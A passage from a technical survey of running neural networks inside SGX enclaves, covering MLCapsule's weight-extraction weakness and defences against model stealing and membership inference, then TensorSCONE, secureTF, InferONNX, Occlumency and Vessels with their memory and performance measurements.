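where x is the input, W the weight matrix and b the biases. An input of all zeros returns b. An input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere returns b plus one column of W. With 4,097 calls, the customer recovers all 16.8 million weights of a 4096 × 4096 layer exactly. At 97 milliseconds a call, this takes less than seven minutes.

The attack assumes that the service app can call a layer with any input, and that the layer returns its sums before applying a nonlinear function. If both hold, the attack is far more damaging than black-box stealing, which takes tens of thousands of queries and yields only an approximate copy of the model. The provider could prevent the attack by keeping intermediate results in the enclave or encrypting them whenever they leave. Without one of these changes, the secrecy proof does not apply to the prototype.

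### Where the added time went

VGG-16 took 1,145 milliseconds with MLCapsule layers and 736 with standard ones, a slowdown of 1.55 times, compared with 2.16 times for MobileNet. Hanzlik and colleagues averaged 100 runs of each network, and for the baseline they ran the same library on the same processor outside SGX.

Most of the convolutional layers tested ran only slightly slower in the enclave, or no slower at all. Of the three ordinary convolutions, two were about 1.2 times slower and the third was 2.3 times slower. MobileNet uses depthwise separable convolutions, which need less computation. They filter each channel of the image separately and then mix the channels. Two of these took the same time inside and outside the enclave, to the nearest millisecond, and the third was 1.5 times slower inside.

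Fully connected layers did much worse, with factors from about 12 to 25. The factors were much lower without compiler optimisation, so Hanzlik and colleagues suspected that the compiler could optimise ordinary code better than code that calls SGX functions. Their timings suggest a different cause. The last two columns below give the time in the enclave minus the time outside it.

| Weight matrix | In the enclave | Outside | Factor | Added time, optimised | Added time, unoptimised |
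|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.234 ms | 0.020 ms | 11.7 | 0.21 ms | 0.24 ms |
| 512 × 512 | 0.865 ms | 0.062 ms | 14.0 | 0.80 ms | 0.88 ms |
| 1024 × 1024 | 4.04 ms | 0.244 ms | 16.5 | 3.8 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 2048 × 2048 | 26.9 ms | 1.09 ms | 24.7 | 25.9 ms | 27.0 ms |
| 4096 × 4096 | 96.8 ms | 4.65 ms | 20.8 | 92.2 ms | 87.6 ms |

Compiler optimisation hardly changed the time that the enclave added. For the largest layer, it saved 36 milliseconds outside the enclave and 32 inside, leaving an overhead of about 90 milliseconds. This overhead looked large only because the arithmetic had become so fast. Across the five layers, it was between 0.8 and 1.6 milliseconds per megabyte of weights, which is consistent with copying and decrypting weights that are each used in only one multiplication.

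Two of the convolutions support this explanation. Both have 512 input and 512 output channels, and so the same 9 MB of weights. One applies its filters at 28 × 28 positions and the other at 14 × 14, so the first uses each weight four times as often. The first took 61 milliseconds in the enclave and 51 outside, and the second took 30 and 13. The added times, 10 and 17 milliseconds, are of the same order, but the second layer slowed down proportionally more because it does only a quarter of the arithmetic.

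At the rates above, decrypting MobileNet's 16 MB of weights should have added about 25 milliseconds, but the enclave added 230. The rest probably comes from moving activations across the enclave boundary at every layer. A convolution with 64 channels on a 224 × 224 grid also took 14 milliseconds longer in the enclave, though it has only 144 KB of weights. Its input and output activations take up about 12 MB each.

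At the same rates, VGG-16 should take an extra 420 to 850 milliseconds. The measured increase was 409 milliseconds, surprisingly low for a network whose largest layer should have forced heavy paging. The slowdown factor of 1.55 is also low partly because the baseline was slow. If better code had halved the unprotected time without changing the added 409 milliseconds, the factor would have been 2.1.

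### Detecting crafted inputs

Hanzlik and colleagues also added defences against the three black-box attacks that shielding alone does not stop. Because each input passes through the enclave, the enclave can inspect it and withhold or alter the output without contacting the provider.

The first defence addresses reverse engineering. In kennen-io, the strongest known attack, the attacker sends a model specially crafted images and infers facts about its design and training from the answers. Hanzlik and colleagues trained a small network to recognise such images, using 4,500 crafted ones and 4,500 ordinary ones from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It made no errors when tested on another 500 of each. The check adds 0.83 milliseconds per image, and the enclave can refuse service at the first crafted input.

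A perfect score on 500 ordinary images is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, which would annoy a paying customer who sends thousands of queries. A bigger limitation, which Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge, is that kennen-io was not designed to avoid detection. They did not test an attacker who adjusts the images to look ordinary. The defence also adds little protection in MLCapsule itself, because the customer can read much of what kennen-io reveals, such as filter sizes and the type of nonlinear function, in the enclave code. It would be more useful to a provider who also hid the code.

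### PRADA and model stealing

MLCapsule defends against model stealing with a detector from *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018). The detector is based on the observation that attackers with few real images make synthetic ones, usually by shifting earlier queries a fixed distance in a chosen direction. The distances between their queries therefore bunch around a few values, whereas the distances between a normal user's queries roughly follow a bell curve.

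For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest stored query that the model placed in the same class and records the distance between them. It stores the new query only if that distance is large enough, so the stored set grows more slowly as queries accumulate. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA discards outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether the distances follow a bell curve. The test gives a value between 0 and 1, which is low when the fit is poor, and PRADA reports an attack if the value falls below a threshold chosen by the provider.

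Juuti and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier and a classifier of German road signs. On digits, with a threshold of 0.96, it caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and raised no false alarms. It did not detect a third attack, which begins with thousands of random images, until query 5,560. On road signs, a threshold of 0.87 gave no false alarms but missed one of four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught all four but produced many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly while driving towards it, which is an ordinary use of such a classifier.

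Hanzlik and colleagues measured PRADA's overhead in an enclave holding 3,000 earlier queries, which they assumed corresponded to about 5,000 harmless queries.

| Images | In the enclave | Outside | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 35 ms | 2.6 ms | 13.5 |
| CIFAR, small colour photographs | 38 ms | 10.1 ms | 3.8 |
| German road signs | 2,200 ms | 440 ms | 5 |

The road-sign figure is nearly twice the time that VGG-16 needs in the enclave, partly because the images are unusually large. At 215 × 215 pixels in three colours, 3,000 of them take over 400 MB even at one byte per value, far more than the enclave can hold. The road signs in Juuti and colleagues' tests averaged 9.3 KB each. Hanzlik and colleagues also compared each query with the whole stored set, although PRADA only needs comparisons with stored images in the same class. A careful implementation could probably run much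 faster.

Evasion is the more serious problem, and Juuti and colleagues were the first to describe it. An attacker can add dummy queries to restore the bell curve, which they estimate multiplies the number of queries by 4 to 11. Hiding a 1,600-query attack on the digit classifier would take 14,274 dummies, and the whole attack would cost about $24 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries. The estimate is a lower bound, because they calculated the distances the dummies would need but did not produce the images, and several simple ways of producing them failed.

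Later attackers did not need dummies. The KnockoffNets attack sends ordinary photographs, often of unrelated subjects, and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Because it uses no synthetic images, the distances between its queries don't show the bunching that PRADA looks for. *HODA* (2021) describes PRADA as unable to detect attacks that use natural samples. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA missed an attack that queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from the related CIFAR-100 collection. The paper also lists two newer attacks, DFME and DFMS, that PRADA fails to handle. PRADA still catches the attacks it was built for, but a provider in 2026 could not rely on it against a competent attacker.

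MLCapsule does help against a different evasion, in which an attacker spreads queries over many accounts because PRADA examines each client separately. On a server, a new account may be free, but each new MLCapsule enclave must be set up with the provider, who can link it to a person and refuse further business after an attack.

### Adding noise to confident answers

A classifier usually returns a probability for every class, and it tends to be more confident about records from its training data. A simple membership attack therefore guesses that any record with a high-confidence answer was in the training data. The third defence distorts the probabilities more when the classifier is more confident.

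Let P be the list of probabilities for n classes. Its entropy, H(P) = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ, is zero when the model is certain and reaches log n when all classes are equally likely. The enclave computes

α = 1 − H(P) / log n

and returns

P′ = (1 − cα)P + cαT.

Here T is the prior, the share of each class in the training data, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that the provider chooses to set the strength of the defence. The output is a weighted average of the model's answer and an answer that does not depend on the input.

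Suppose a model with three classes returns (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the provider sets c to 0.5 and the prior is uniform. The entropy is 0.394 and log 3 is 1.099, so α is 0.641 and cα is 0.32. The first probability becomes 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.333, or 0.72, and each of the others becomes 0.14. A less confident output such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an α below 0.01 and hardly changes.

Hanzlik and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, trained on half of CIFAR-100. They measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.97 without noise and fell to almost 0.5 as c approached 0.5. At that setting, the probability of the correct class changed by less than 0.25 on average. The defence took 0.026 milliseconds.

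MLCapsule also states that the predicted label never changes. This is true for a uniform prior, which adds the same amount to every class and so preserves their order, but it can fail for other priors. For example, a model trained on data with class shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 might give the answer (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). With c at 0.5, the first probability drops to 0.46 and the second rises to 0.49, so the enclave reports the second class instead of the first. The experiment would not have revealed this problem because CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in each class. A medical dataset in which most patients are healthy could reveal it. The provider can avoid the problem by always using a uniform T.

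The fall to 0.5 may also overstate the protection, because the test used an attacker who did not adapt to the defense. In the three-class example, the enclave turns a completely certain answer, (1, 0, 0), into (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), but it turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.72. An attacker who looks for the most confident outputs will therefore miss the records the model was most certain about. An attacker who has read the formula in the enclave's code could look for outputs near 0.67 instead and might recover part of the signal.

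Attackers can also ignore the probabilities. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered a record step by step until the model's label changed. Records from the training data tend to need a larger change, so the size of the change reveals membership. On CIFAR-100, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the probabilities. They also tested MemGuard, another defence that disguises probabilities and keeps labels. On a dataset of shopping records, MemGuard cut the accuracy of the probability-based attack from 86.1% to 50.0%, the same as guessing. A label-only attack was right 87.4% of the time with or without MemGuard.

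MLCapsule's noise was not among the defences they tested, but the formula shows that, with a uniform prior, the noise leaves the labels unchanged, so a label-only attack works equally well with or without it. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, similarly found that their attacks got past most of the defences they tried, except heavy regularisation. This is a set of training penalties that stop a model from fitting its examples too closely, and it also made the model less accurate. Yang Zhang had been one of MLCapsule's designers.

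A query limit makes these attacks more expensive but doesn't stop them. The strongest single attack by Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries per record, which they priced at 25 cents, and a cruder one did well with fewer than 300. *OSLO* (2024) presents an attack that needs only a single query. All of these results come from models that overfit, and the attacks weaken as the training set grows. A provider with sensitive data can protect it better by changing how the model is trained. Choquette-Choo and colleagues got the best balance of privacy and accuracy by starting from a model trained on public data and then training it with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result.

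### The customer stores the counter

A customer who restores an old sealed file resets both the query count and PRADA's record of earlier queries. This weakness is known as rollback. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge it and refer to hardware counters and to schemes in which several machines track the latest state, but their prototype included neither.

A hardware counter that only goes up stops the customer from restoring an old file, but it may not stop them from running two copies of the enclave at once. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) explains this attack, known as cloning. SGX does not limit how many copies of an enclave a machine can run, and every copy can open the same sealed file. Suppose a customer has paid for 1,000 queries and used none. They start two copies, and each reads a count of zero before the other has saved anything. If the enclaves check the hardware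 counter only at start-up, both pass, and the customer gets 2,000 answers.

Briongos and Soriente examined 72 SGX systems and found 14 open to cloning, including three that used hardware counters. MLCapsule was not one of the 72, but it depends on a stored count, as does one of their examples, a password manager that limits guesses. An enclave should detect a second copy if it raises the hardware counter before every answer and stops when the new value is not the one it expected. Briongos and Soriente propose a different remedy, in which copies detect each other through their effect on the processor's cache. It adds about 800 lines of trusted code and slowed their test programs by at most 4%.

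The signed-hash version of MLCapsule avoids the problem because the provider counts the queries. A cloned or restored enclave still needs a fresh signature for every new input. The customer therefore has to be online for each query, although the input stays on their machine.

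## 2019 to 2021: TensorFlow inside enclaves

A team that wants to run a neural network in an enclave can port a whole machine-learning framework or write a small runtime that only performs inference. Hanzlik and colleagues chose a small library for MLCapsule because enclaves lack system services that TensorFlow, Google's framework, needs, and they considered porting it "not feasible at this point". But SCONE provides most of these services, and its makers were already recommending it for TensorFlow Lite, a reduced version for phones, in Scontain's *TensorFlow Lite Use Case* (2018). A port of full TensorFlow followed in February 2019.

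### Supported models against memory and trusted code

A full framework runs almost any model its users can build, and its own developers maintain it, whereas a small runtime supports only the operations that somebody has written for it. The compiler onnx2c, for example, turns a model into plain C code that needs only the standard C maths library. It reads ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that stores a model as a graph of standard operations so that the same software can run models from different frameworks. However, onnx2c supports only about half of the ONNX operations, according to *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026).

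A small runtime uses less memory and adds fewer lines of trusted code. *Privado* takes a model in ONNX format and compiles only the parts of the Torch framework that the model needs, which removes about a third of Torch's 30,000 lines of mathematical and neural-network code. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020) puts Privado's trusted code at 19,000 lines and that of TF Trusted, which runs TensorFlow Lite in an enclave, at 38,000. The TF Trusted count is probably low, because it leaves out most of the libraries that TF Trusted depends on.

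### How TensorSCONE works

For *TensorSCONE* (2019), Kunkel, Quoc and colleagues compiled TensorFlow against SCONE's modified C library. They used full TensorFlow for training and TensorFlow Lite, which cannot train, for classification.

TensorFlow spends most of its system call time in futex, the call threads use to wait for one another. When TensorFlow Lite classified 1,000 images, futex accounted for 98.7% of that time. When a thread waits, SCONE can switch to another one inside the enclave, so the processor has to leave the enclave only when no thread is ready.

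SCONE encrypts files and network traffic through two components called shields, so TensorFlow's own code does not have to. The file system shield encrypts the files the user chooses and uses protected memory to store the information needed to check each file. The network shield uses TLS, the protocol that secures websites.

The port still required changes. Python loads libraries while it runs, after the processor has fixed the enclave's measurement, so attestation would not cover them. TensorFlow's Python packages also needed fork, which the released version of SCONE did not support. Kunkel and colleagues therefore supported only C++. Users could define a network in Python and export it, but they had to write the training loop and manage its threads in C++. Their claim that existing applications could run unmodified did not hold for most TensorFlow users, who write in Python.

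### Separating the library from the hardware

Kunkel and colleagues timed Inception-v4, an image classifier with a 163 MB model file, on a Xeon E3-1280 v6 server processor. Besides the enclave version, they ran TensorFlow Lite on ordinary Linux, both with glibc, the usual C library, and with musl, the smaller one from which SCONE's library derives. They also ran SCONE in simulation mode, which executes the same code without SGX and so avoids memory encryption and secure paging.

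| Configuration | Images per second | Relative to glibc |
|---|---|---|
| Linux with glibc | 2.685 | 1 |
| Linux with musl | 2.081 | 0.78 |
| SCONE, simulation mode | 2.314 | 0.86 |
| SCONE, in an SGX enclave | 0.848 | 0.32 |

The enclave version was 3.2 times slower than TensorFlow Lite with glibc. The software layer accounts for a factor of 1.16 and SGX for a factor of 2.7. SCONE in simulation mode was even faster than plain musl, probably because it handles some system calls without switching to the kernel. (Kunkel and colleagues describe the 0.32 as relative to musl, but their table divides by the glibc figure. Relative to musl it is 0.41.)

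The paper attributes most of the hardware overhead to paging. Classification needed about 330 MB of memory, but only roughly 90 MB of EPC was usable. File encryption added only about 2% to the time in the enclave.

Training slowed down more. The test trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps of 128 images each. Training took three times as long in the enclave as in simulation mode with one thread, and six times as long with four. Extra threads made almost no difference in simulation but nearly doubled the time in the enclave, presumably because they competed for the same EPC.

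Other measurements also show that the software layer adds little delay. *SGX-LKL* (2019) describes a library operating system built from the Linux kernel and tests full TensorFlow on it in a simulated 12.5 GB enclave. Inference throughput was 20 to 42% higher than on ordinary Linux, because system calls had become plain function calls. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCONE's layer added no measurable delay to a language model in a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 GPU. Arnautov was one of SCONE's designers, so this is not an independent test.

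### secureTF and keys for many machines

*secureTF* (Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) describes TensorSCONE's successor, a commercial product for clusters of machines. The product could run Python because SCONE had added support for fork, and it used the file system shield to check libraries loaded at run time.

A cloud service starts new copies of a program when demand rises, and each new enclave needs attestation before it receives any keys. With Intel's attestation service, this involved several exchanges over the internet. secureTF instead runs its own Configuration and Attestation Service (CAS) on the local cluster, inside an enclave:

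1. The user attests the CAS and gives it the keys and certificates for the application.
2. Each new TensorFlow enclave sends its attestation to the CAS.
3. The CAS checks the attestation and sends the enclave the keys for its files and network connections.

Attestation and key delivery took about 17 milliseconds, compared with 325 using Intel's service. The CAS also records changes to data, so an attacker cannot substitute an old file unnoticed. But it holds the keys for every machine, so a flaw in it would expose the whole cluster. Quoc and colleagues left out all configuration options that could alter the CAS's behaviour, to prevent an administrator from weakening it.

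*S3ML* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a system from Peking University and Ant Group, has a similar key service for TensorFlow Lite on Occlum. It also handles contention between enclaves that share a machine's EPC. Its designers ran MobileNet on three servers while another enclave consumed large amounts of EPC. When requests went to each server in turn, the slowest 1% took at least 815 milliseconds. When S3ML diverted requests away from servers with heavy paging, that figure fell to 36 milliseconds.

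### Distributed training and production use

Quoc and colleagues used secureTF to train a network on the MNIST digits, with up to three servers. Three workers were 2.57 times as fast as one, but secureTF was about 14 times slower than ordinary TensorFlow. In simulation mode it was 6 times slower than ordinary TensorFlow, or 2.3 times slower without network encryption.

These figures split the slowdown into a factor of 2.3 for SGX, 2.6 for encrypting the traffic between machines, and 2.3 for the rest of the software. A scheduling fault in SCONE, since fixed, contributed to the software factor. Most of the slowdown in this test would have remained with unlimited enclave memory, although Quoc and colleagues concluded that the small EPC made secure training infeasible. *SGX-LKL* also reports a large slowdown from network encryption. Distributed training with four workers ran 3% slower than on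 ordinary Linux when the traffic was unencrypted, and at about half the speed of ordinary Linux when it was encrypted.

Four customers used secureTF in production, and Quoc and colleagues describe two applications. In one, a company converts handwritten documents into text in a public cloud. It encrypts its Python code and models, and its customers attest the enclave before sending their documents. In the other, hospitals jointly train a model to diagnose brain tumours. Each hospital trains on its own patients' data and sends the resulting parameters to an enclave, which combines them. The enclave protects the parameters, which can reveal information about patients, but the training, which is the heavy computation, happens outside it.

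This division fits Quoc and colleagues' main lesson that inference in SGX was practical but training large networks was not. They suggested shrinking input images and waiting for processors with a larger EPC. They also considered using ordinary GPUs, but customers would then have had to trust the GPU and its connection to the processor.

### Why TensorFlow Lite fitted

Quoc and colleagues also ran Inception-v3, whose model file is 91 MB, in an enclave with both versions of TensorFlow. TensorFlow Lite took 0.697 seconds and full TensorFlow took 49.782 seconds, about 71 times as long. They attribute the gap to program size. Of about 94 MB of EPC, the TensorFlow Lite program took up 1.9 MB and full TensorFlow took up 87.4 MB, which left less than 7 MB for weights and activations before paging began.

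Size alone cannot explain why full TensorFlow took 50 seconds, since TensorFlow Lite needed 330 MB for Inception-v4 in Kunkel and colleagues' test and still took only about 1.2 seconds per image. Full TensorFlow may access its memory in a less regular order, which SCONE's designers had found to be far slower once data exceeds the EPC. It may also have spent part of the time starting up. Quoc and colleagues give no times for this comparison outside the enclave, so the share due to SGX is unknown.

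A model's file size is also a poor guide to how much memory it needs. With TensorFlow Lite on one thread, SGX slowed the 42 MB DenseNet by a factor of 1.39 and the 163 MB Inception-v4 by only 1.12. DenseNet has few weights but produces many activations, and in *Privado*'s tests it used more enclave memory than any other model, 547 MB. The slowdown for Inception-v4 is well below the factor of 2.7 that Kunkel and colleagues measured, possibly because arithmetic takes longer on one thread, so paging makes up a smaller share of the time.

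The library layer also uses memory. Quoc and colleagues found that secureTF ran DenseNet at almost the same speed as a Graphene-based system from Intel, but ran Inception-v4 about 1.4 times faster. They attribute the difference to SCONE's smaller C library.

### What quantisation gives up

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 instead of 32, which cuts weight memory to a quarter. It would shrink Inception-v4 from 163 MB to about 41 MB. TensorFlow Lite supports quantised models but does not require them, and Quoc and colleagues mention quantisation only as future work.

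A simple version works as follows. If the weights in a layer lie between a and b, the step size is

s = (b − a) / 255,

and each weight w becomes the whole number q nearest to (w − a) / s. The runtime recovers an approximate weight, a + sq, which differs from the original by at most s/2. For weights between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.004. A single unusually large weight widens the range and makes every other weight in the layer less precise.

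Quantisation errors can add up across layers and change a prediction. Quantisation therefore conflicts with one design goal of TensorSCONE and secureTF, matching the accuracy of ordinary TensorFlow. Kunkel and colleagues could check their port by confirming that it gave the same percentages for the top four labels, but a quantised model would probably fail that check.

Quantisation also may not save time. Ma and colleagues tested the original and quantised forms of MobileNet and EfficientNet-Lite, but did not report their accuracy. With S3ML diverting requests away from busy servers, both forms of MobileNet responded equally fast. For EfficientNet-Lite, the slowest 1% of responses took at least 429 milliseconds with the quantised model and 218 milliseconds with the original. Both models were small, so they had less to gain from using less memory than Inception-v4 would.

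### InferONNX and the cost of a compact runtime

*InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) returned to the small runtime, running Tract, an inference engine written in Rust, inside Occlum. The test machine had an older desktop processor with about 100 MB of usable EPC. Tract reads ONNX files, so it can run models from TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis chose an engine that interprets models rather than a compiler because compiled code from an untrusted model provider could contain instructions that leak a client's data, whereas an ONNX file only lists operations for the engine to perform.

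The engine takes 46 MB, compared with about 760 MB for PyTorch and 1.3 GB for TensorFlow. Occlum's files and other libraries bring the total to 59 MB, which leaves about 41 MB for a model. InferONNX therefore divides larger models into parts and loads them from disk one after another. It works backwards through the model's operations, starting a new part whenever adding the next operation would exceed the EPC, and gives each especially demanding operation its own part. EfficientNet V2, at 451 MB, needs 77 parts. The method does not help when a single operation is larger than the EPC.

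Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis report a maximum slowdown of 3.65 times, for EfficientNet V2, when the whole model is already in memory. Loading and decrypting the large models from disk for each request made them another 3.84 to 6.2 times slower, so EfficientNet V2 was at least 14 times slower than the unprotected version in memory. Dividing EfficientNet V2 into parts made it 4.04 times faster, which reduced the slowdown to between about 3.5 and 5.6 times. Dividing the two smallest models barely sped them up.

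Several of these teams tested Inception-v3, which allows a rough comparison of absolute times. Their processors and thread counts were not all the same.

| Software in the enclave | Time per image | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|---|
| Full TensorFlow on SCONE | 49.8 s | Unknown |
| Torch code generated by Privado | 8.6 s | 1.3 |
| ONNX engine on Occlum, model in memory | About 1.3–1.4 s | 2.2–2.4 |
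| TensorFlow Lite on SCONE | 0.7 s | About 1.2, in a separate test |

Privado's slowdown is small because its code was already slow outside the enclave, taking 6.6 seconds per image. A small runtime saves memory but may lack the optimised arithmetic of a widely used framework. TensorFlow Lite offered both a small runtime and optimised arithmetic, but it supported fewer operations than full TensorFlow.

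On these early SGX machines, the framework's size mattered more than the library operating system. InferONNX's engine accounts for 46 of its 59 MB, leaving about 13 MB for Occlum's files and everything else. Full TensorFlow would have nearly filled the EPC even if the library layer had taken no memory. The *SGX-LKL* tests suggest that full TensorFlow runs well on a library operating system when paging is not a factor, so larger enclaves remove much of the speed advantage of a small runtime. A small runtime still has less trusted code, which remains a reason to choose one.

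## 2019 to 2023: fitting networks into scarce enclave memory

A smaller framework leaves more of the EPC free, but a network such as VGG-16 still needs more than ten times the EPC of early SGX machines. During secure paging, the operating system evicts pages without information about which ones the network will need next. The network's memory needs are predictable, however, because it runs its layers in a fixed sequence and its architecture determines the size of every buffer. Between 2019 and 2023, several teams used this predictability to plan an enclave's memory in advance, so that secure paging seldom occurred.

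### Occlumency and public weights

*Occlumency* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2019) ported the Caffe framework to SGX and ran eight image-recognition networks in an enclave. Inference was on average 6.4 times slower than outside the enclave. Even GoogLeNet, which has only 27 MB of weights, needed slightly more than 90 MB of memory.

Occlumency saves enclave memory partly by keeping the network's weights unencrypted in ordinary memory and copying each layer's weights into the enclave shortly before the layer runs. This avoids the encryption and decryption that secure paging requires. Many app developers use published, pre-trained networks, so only the user's image and the result are private. A provider with a secret model would have to load the whole model into the enclave and accept the overhead of secure paging.

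The cloud operator could still alter public weights, for instance to make a speech recogniser report a command that nobody gave. The enclave therefore holds a hash for each layer, computed beforehand on a trusted machine, and checks the weights against these hashes after copying them. One thread copies weights, another checks them and a third runs the network. Running these threads in parallel cut latency by 17.5%. Lee and colleagues also tried checking the weights in place, without copying them. Copying was 27% slower than this, but it prevents an attacker from changing the weights between the check and the computation.

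The hash function, xxHash, is fast but not cryptographic, so it detects accidental errors better than deliberate tampering. Because the weights are public, an attacker can compute their hashes and look for altered weights that match. A cryptographic hash would prevent this but take longer, so the published latencies are probably lower than they would be with reliable checking.

### Convolution in pieces

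Convolution needs a lot of memory besides the weights. Caffe and many other frameworks speed it up by copying the layer's input into a large matrix, so that one matrix multiplication replaces many small ones. With filters of 3 × 3 values, this copies each input value up to nine times. The second convolutional layer of VGG-16 takes 64 channels of 224 × 224 values, so the matrix has

64 × 224 × 224 × 9 ≈ 28.9 million values,

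or about 116 MB at 4 bytes each. This one temporary buffer is larger than the usable EPC.

Occlumency divides the input channels into groups. If I₁ to Iₙ are the expanded inputs of the groups and K₁ to Kₙ the matching parts of the filters, the layer's output is

O = I₁K₁ + I₂K₂ + … + IₙKₙ.

The enclave computes one product at a time, adds it to the output and reuses the buffer. It doubles the number of groups until each expanded input takes less than 32 MB. The layer above needs four groups of about 29 MB. Occlumency also frees each layer's activations after the last layer that uses them has run. None of this changes the model or reduces its accuracy.

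On a Core i7-7700 desktop processor, Occlumency was on average 3.6 times faster than the version that relied on paging. Its latency was on average 72% higher than that of Caffe outside the enclave. The overhead ranged from 22% to 113%, so the "within 72%" in the abstract is the average, not the maximum. GoogLeNet had the lowest overhead, while the networks with large fully connected layers, AlexNet and the two VGG models, had overheads of 79% to 113%.

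An Nvidia Tesla P100 GPU was about 18 times faster than Occlumency on GoogLeNet and the ResNets, and about 125 times faster on AlexNet and the VGG models. But a user who doesn't trust the cloud could not safely use that GPU, so their alternative to Occlumency is to run the network on their own phone. Occlumency was about twice as fast as a Pixel 3 XL, including the time to send the image.

### Dividing layers by row

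In 2021, Truong and colleagues proposed Y-plane partitioning, which divides a convolution's input into groups of a few image rows across all channels. Each group produces finished rows of output, but needs all the layer's weights. When Occlumency divides the input by channel, every group contributes to every output value, so the whole output must stay in the enclave.

Dividing by row suits early layers, which have large outputs and few weights, and dividing by channel suits late ones. Truong and colleagues tested both methods on an enlarged version of VGG-16. Dividing every layer by row required an enclave of at least 68 MB to avoid heavy paging, while dividing every layer by channel required at least 50 MB. Choosing the better method for each layer reduced the minimum to 28 MB.

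Partitioning does not help fully connected layers much. In the largest one in VGG-16, the arithmetic took 0.028 seconds, while loading the weights took 1.1 seconds. Truong and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits instead of 32, or compressed them with some loss of precision, which roughly halved the layer's time. The 16-bit weights left the network's accuracy at 70.4%, and moderate compression lowered it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

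With these changes, VGG-16 took between 1.09 and 2.06 times as long inside the enclave as the original code took outside it. The times were 3.47 seconds inside and 3.17 outside with one virtual core, and 1.67 inside and 0.81 outside with eight. Extra cores sped up the arithmetic more than the loading of weights.

### Why nine networks ran slowly

Vessels (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) protects the weights as well as the user's data. Before building it, the researchers measured how badly an ordinary framework performs in an enclave. They ported Darknet, a small framework written in C, and ran nine networks, one at a time, on a Core i7-6700.

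VGG-16 took 7.43 seconds outside the enclave and 117.79 seconds inside, with 3.76 million page swaps. Across the nine networks, the enclave took about 7.8 times as long on average, and Kim and colleagues describe this as 7 times higher latency. The median was 5.0, but AlexNet and VGG-16, which have large fully connected layers, raised the average with factors of 20.9 and 15.9.

Kim and colleagues then examined how Darknet, TensorFlow and Caffe manage memory. All three reserve buffers for every layer's weights and activations at the start. A buffer's pages enter the EPC when the program first touches them, and the program frees nothing until it has a prediction. But a layer's weights are not needed once that layer has run, and usually only the next layer or a few later ones read its activations. The EPC soon fills with data the network no longer needs. To make room for the next layer, the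 processor has to encrypt these pages and write them to ordinary memory. Outside an enclave, keeping all the buffers does no harm because memory is plentiful.

Weights made up less than half of peak memory for most of the networks, so shrinking the weights alone would not have been enough. Activations took 18% of memory, the second-largest share.

### Tests of Eleos, TensorSCONE and TF Trusted

Kim and colleagues also ran Inception-v3 on three existing systems. The overhead factors below are relative to Darknet for the Darknet-based systems and to TensorFlow Lite for TensorSCONE and TF Trusted.

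| System | Peak memory | Page swaps | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet, unoptimised | 337 MB | 0.93 million | 4.6 |
| Eleos, running Darknet | 430 MB | 135 million, by its own method | 84.0 |
| TensorSCONE | 533 MB | 0.17 million | 3.2 |
| TF Trusted | 1,331 MB | 0.15 million | 20.1 |
| Vessels | 49 MB | 0 | 2.0 |

Eleos replaces secure paging with its own paging code inside the enclave, so the program does not have to leave the enclave to swap a page. Each swap is three to four times faster than an ordinary one. But Eleos translates an address every time the program accesses a value, and a neural network accesses millions of values. Eleos also made about 145 times as many swaps as unoptimised Darknet. It was designed for servers that access memory much less intensively.

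The two TensorFlow Lite systems used more memory than Darknet but swapped far fewer pages, so peak memory is a poor guide to paging. Paging cannot explain why TF Trusted was so slow, since it made slightly fewer swaps than TensorSCONE but had more than six times the overhead. Kim and colleagues used quantised models for both systems and criticise the loss of accuracy, although TensorFlow Lite does not require quantisation.

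### The memory plan, worked by hand

Vessels gives each enclave one pool of memory and decides before inference where every buffer will go. The procedure has five steps:

1. The enclave reads the network's architecture and draws up a dependency graph. This records the size of each layer's weights and output, and which later layers read that output.
2. It works out each buffer's lifespan. Weights live for one layer. An output lives from the layer that produces it to the last layer that reads it.
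3. It sorts the buffers, putting those with the shortest lifespans first.
4. It takes each buffer in turn, finds the highest address already occupied at any point in that buffer's lifespan, and places the buffer just above it.
5. The highest address in the finished plan is the size of the pool.

Suppose a network has four layers with 2, 10, 20 and 40 MB of weights. Its input takes 2 MB, and the layers' outputs take 16, 12, 6 and 1 MB. Each layer reads the output of the one before, and layer 3 also reads the output of layer 1 through a shortcut. An ordinary framework would reserve all 109 MB at once, which is more than the EPC can hold. Vessels would plan as follows, taking the buffers from top to bottom:

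| Buffer | Size | Layers during which it lives | Place in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of layer 1 | 2 MB | 1 | 0–2 MB |
| Input | 2 MB | 1 | 2–4 MB |
| Weights of layer 2 | 10 MB | 2 | 0–10 MB |
| Weights of layer 3 | 20 MB | 3 | 0–20 MB |
| Weights of layer 4 | 40 MB | 4 | 0–40 MB |
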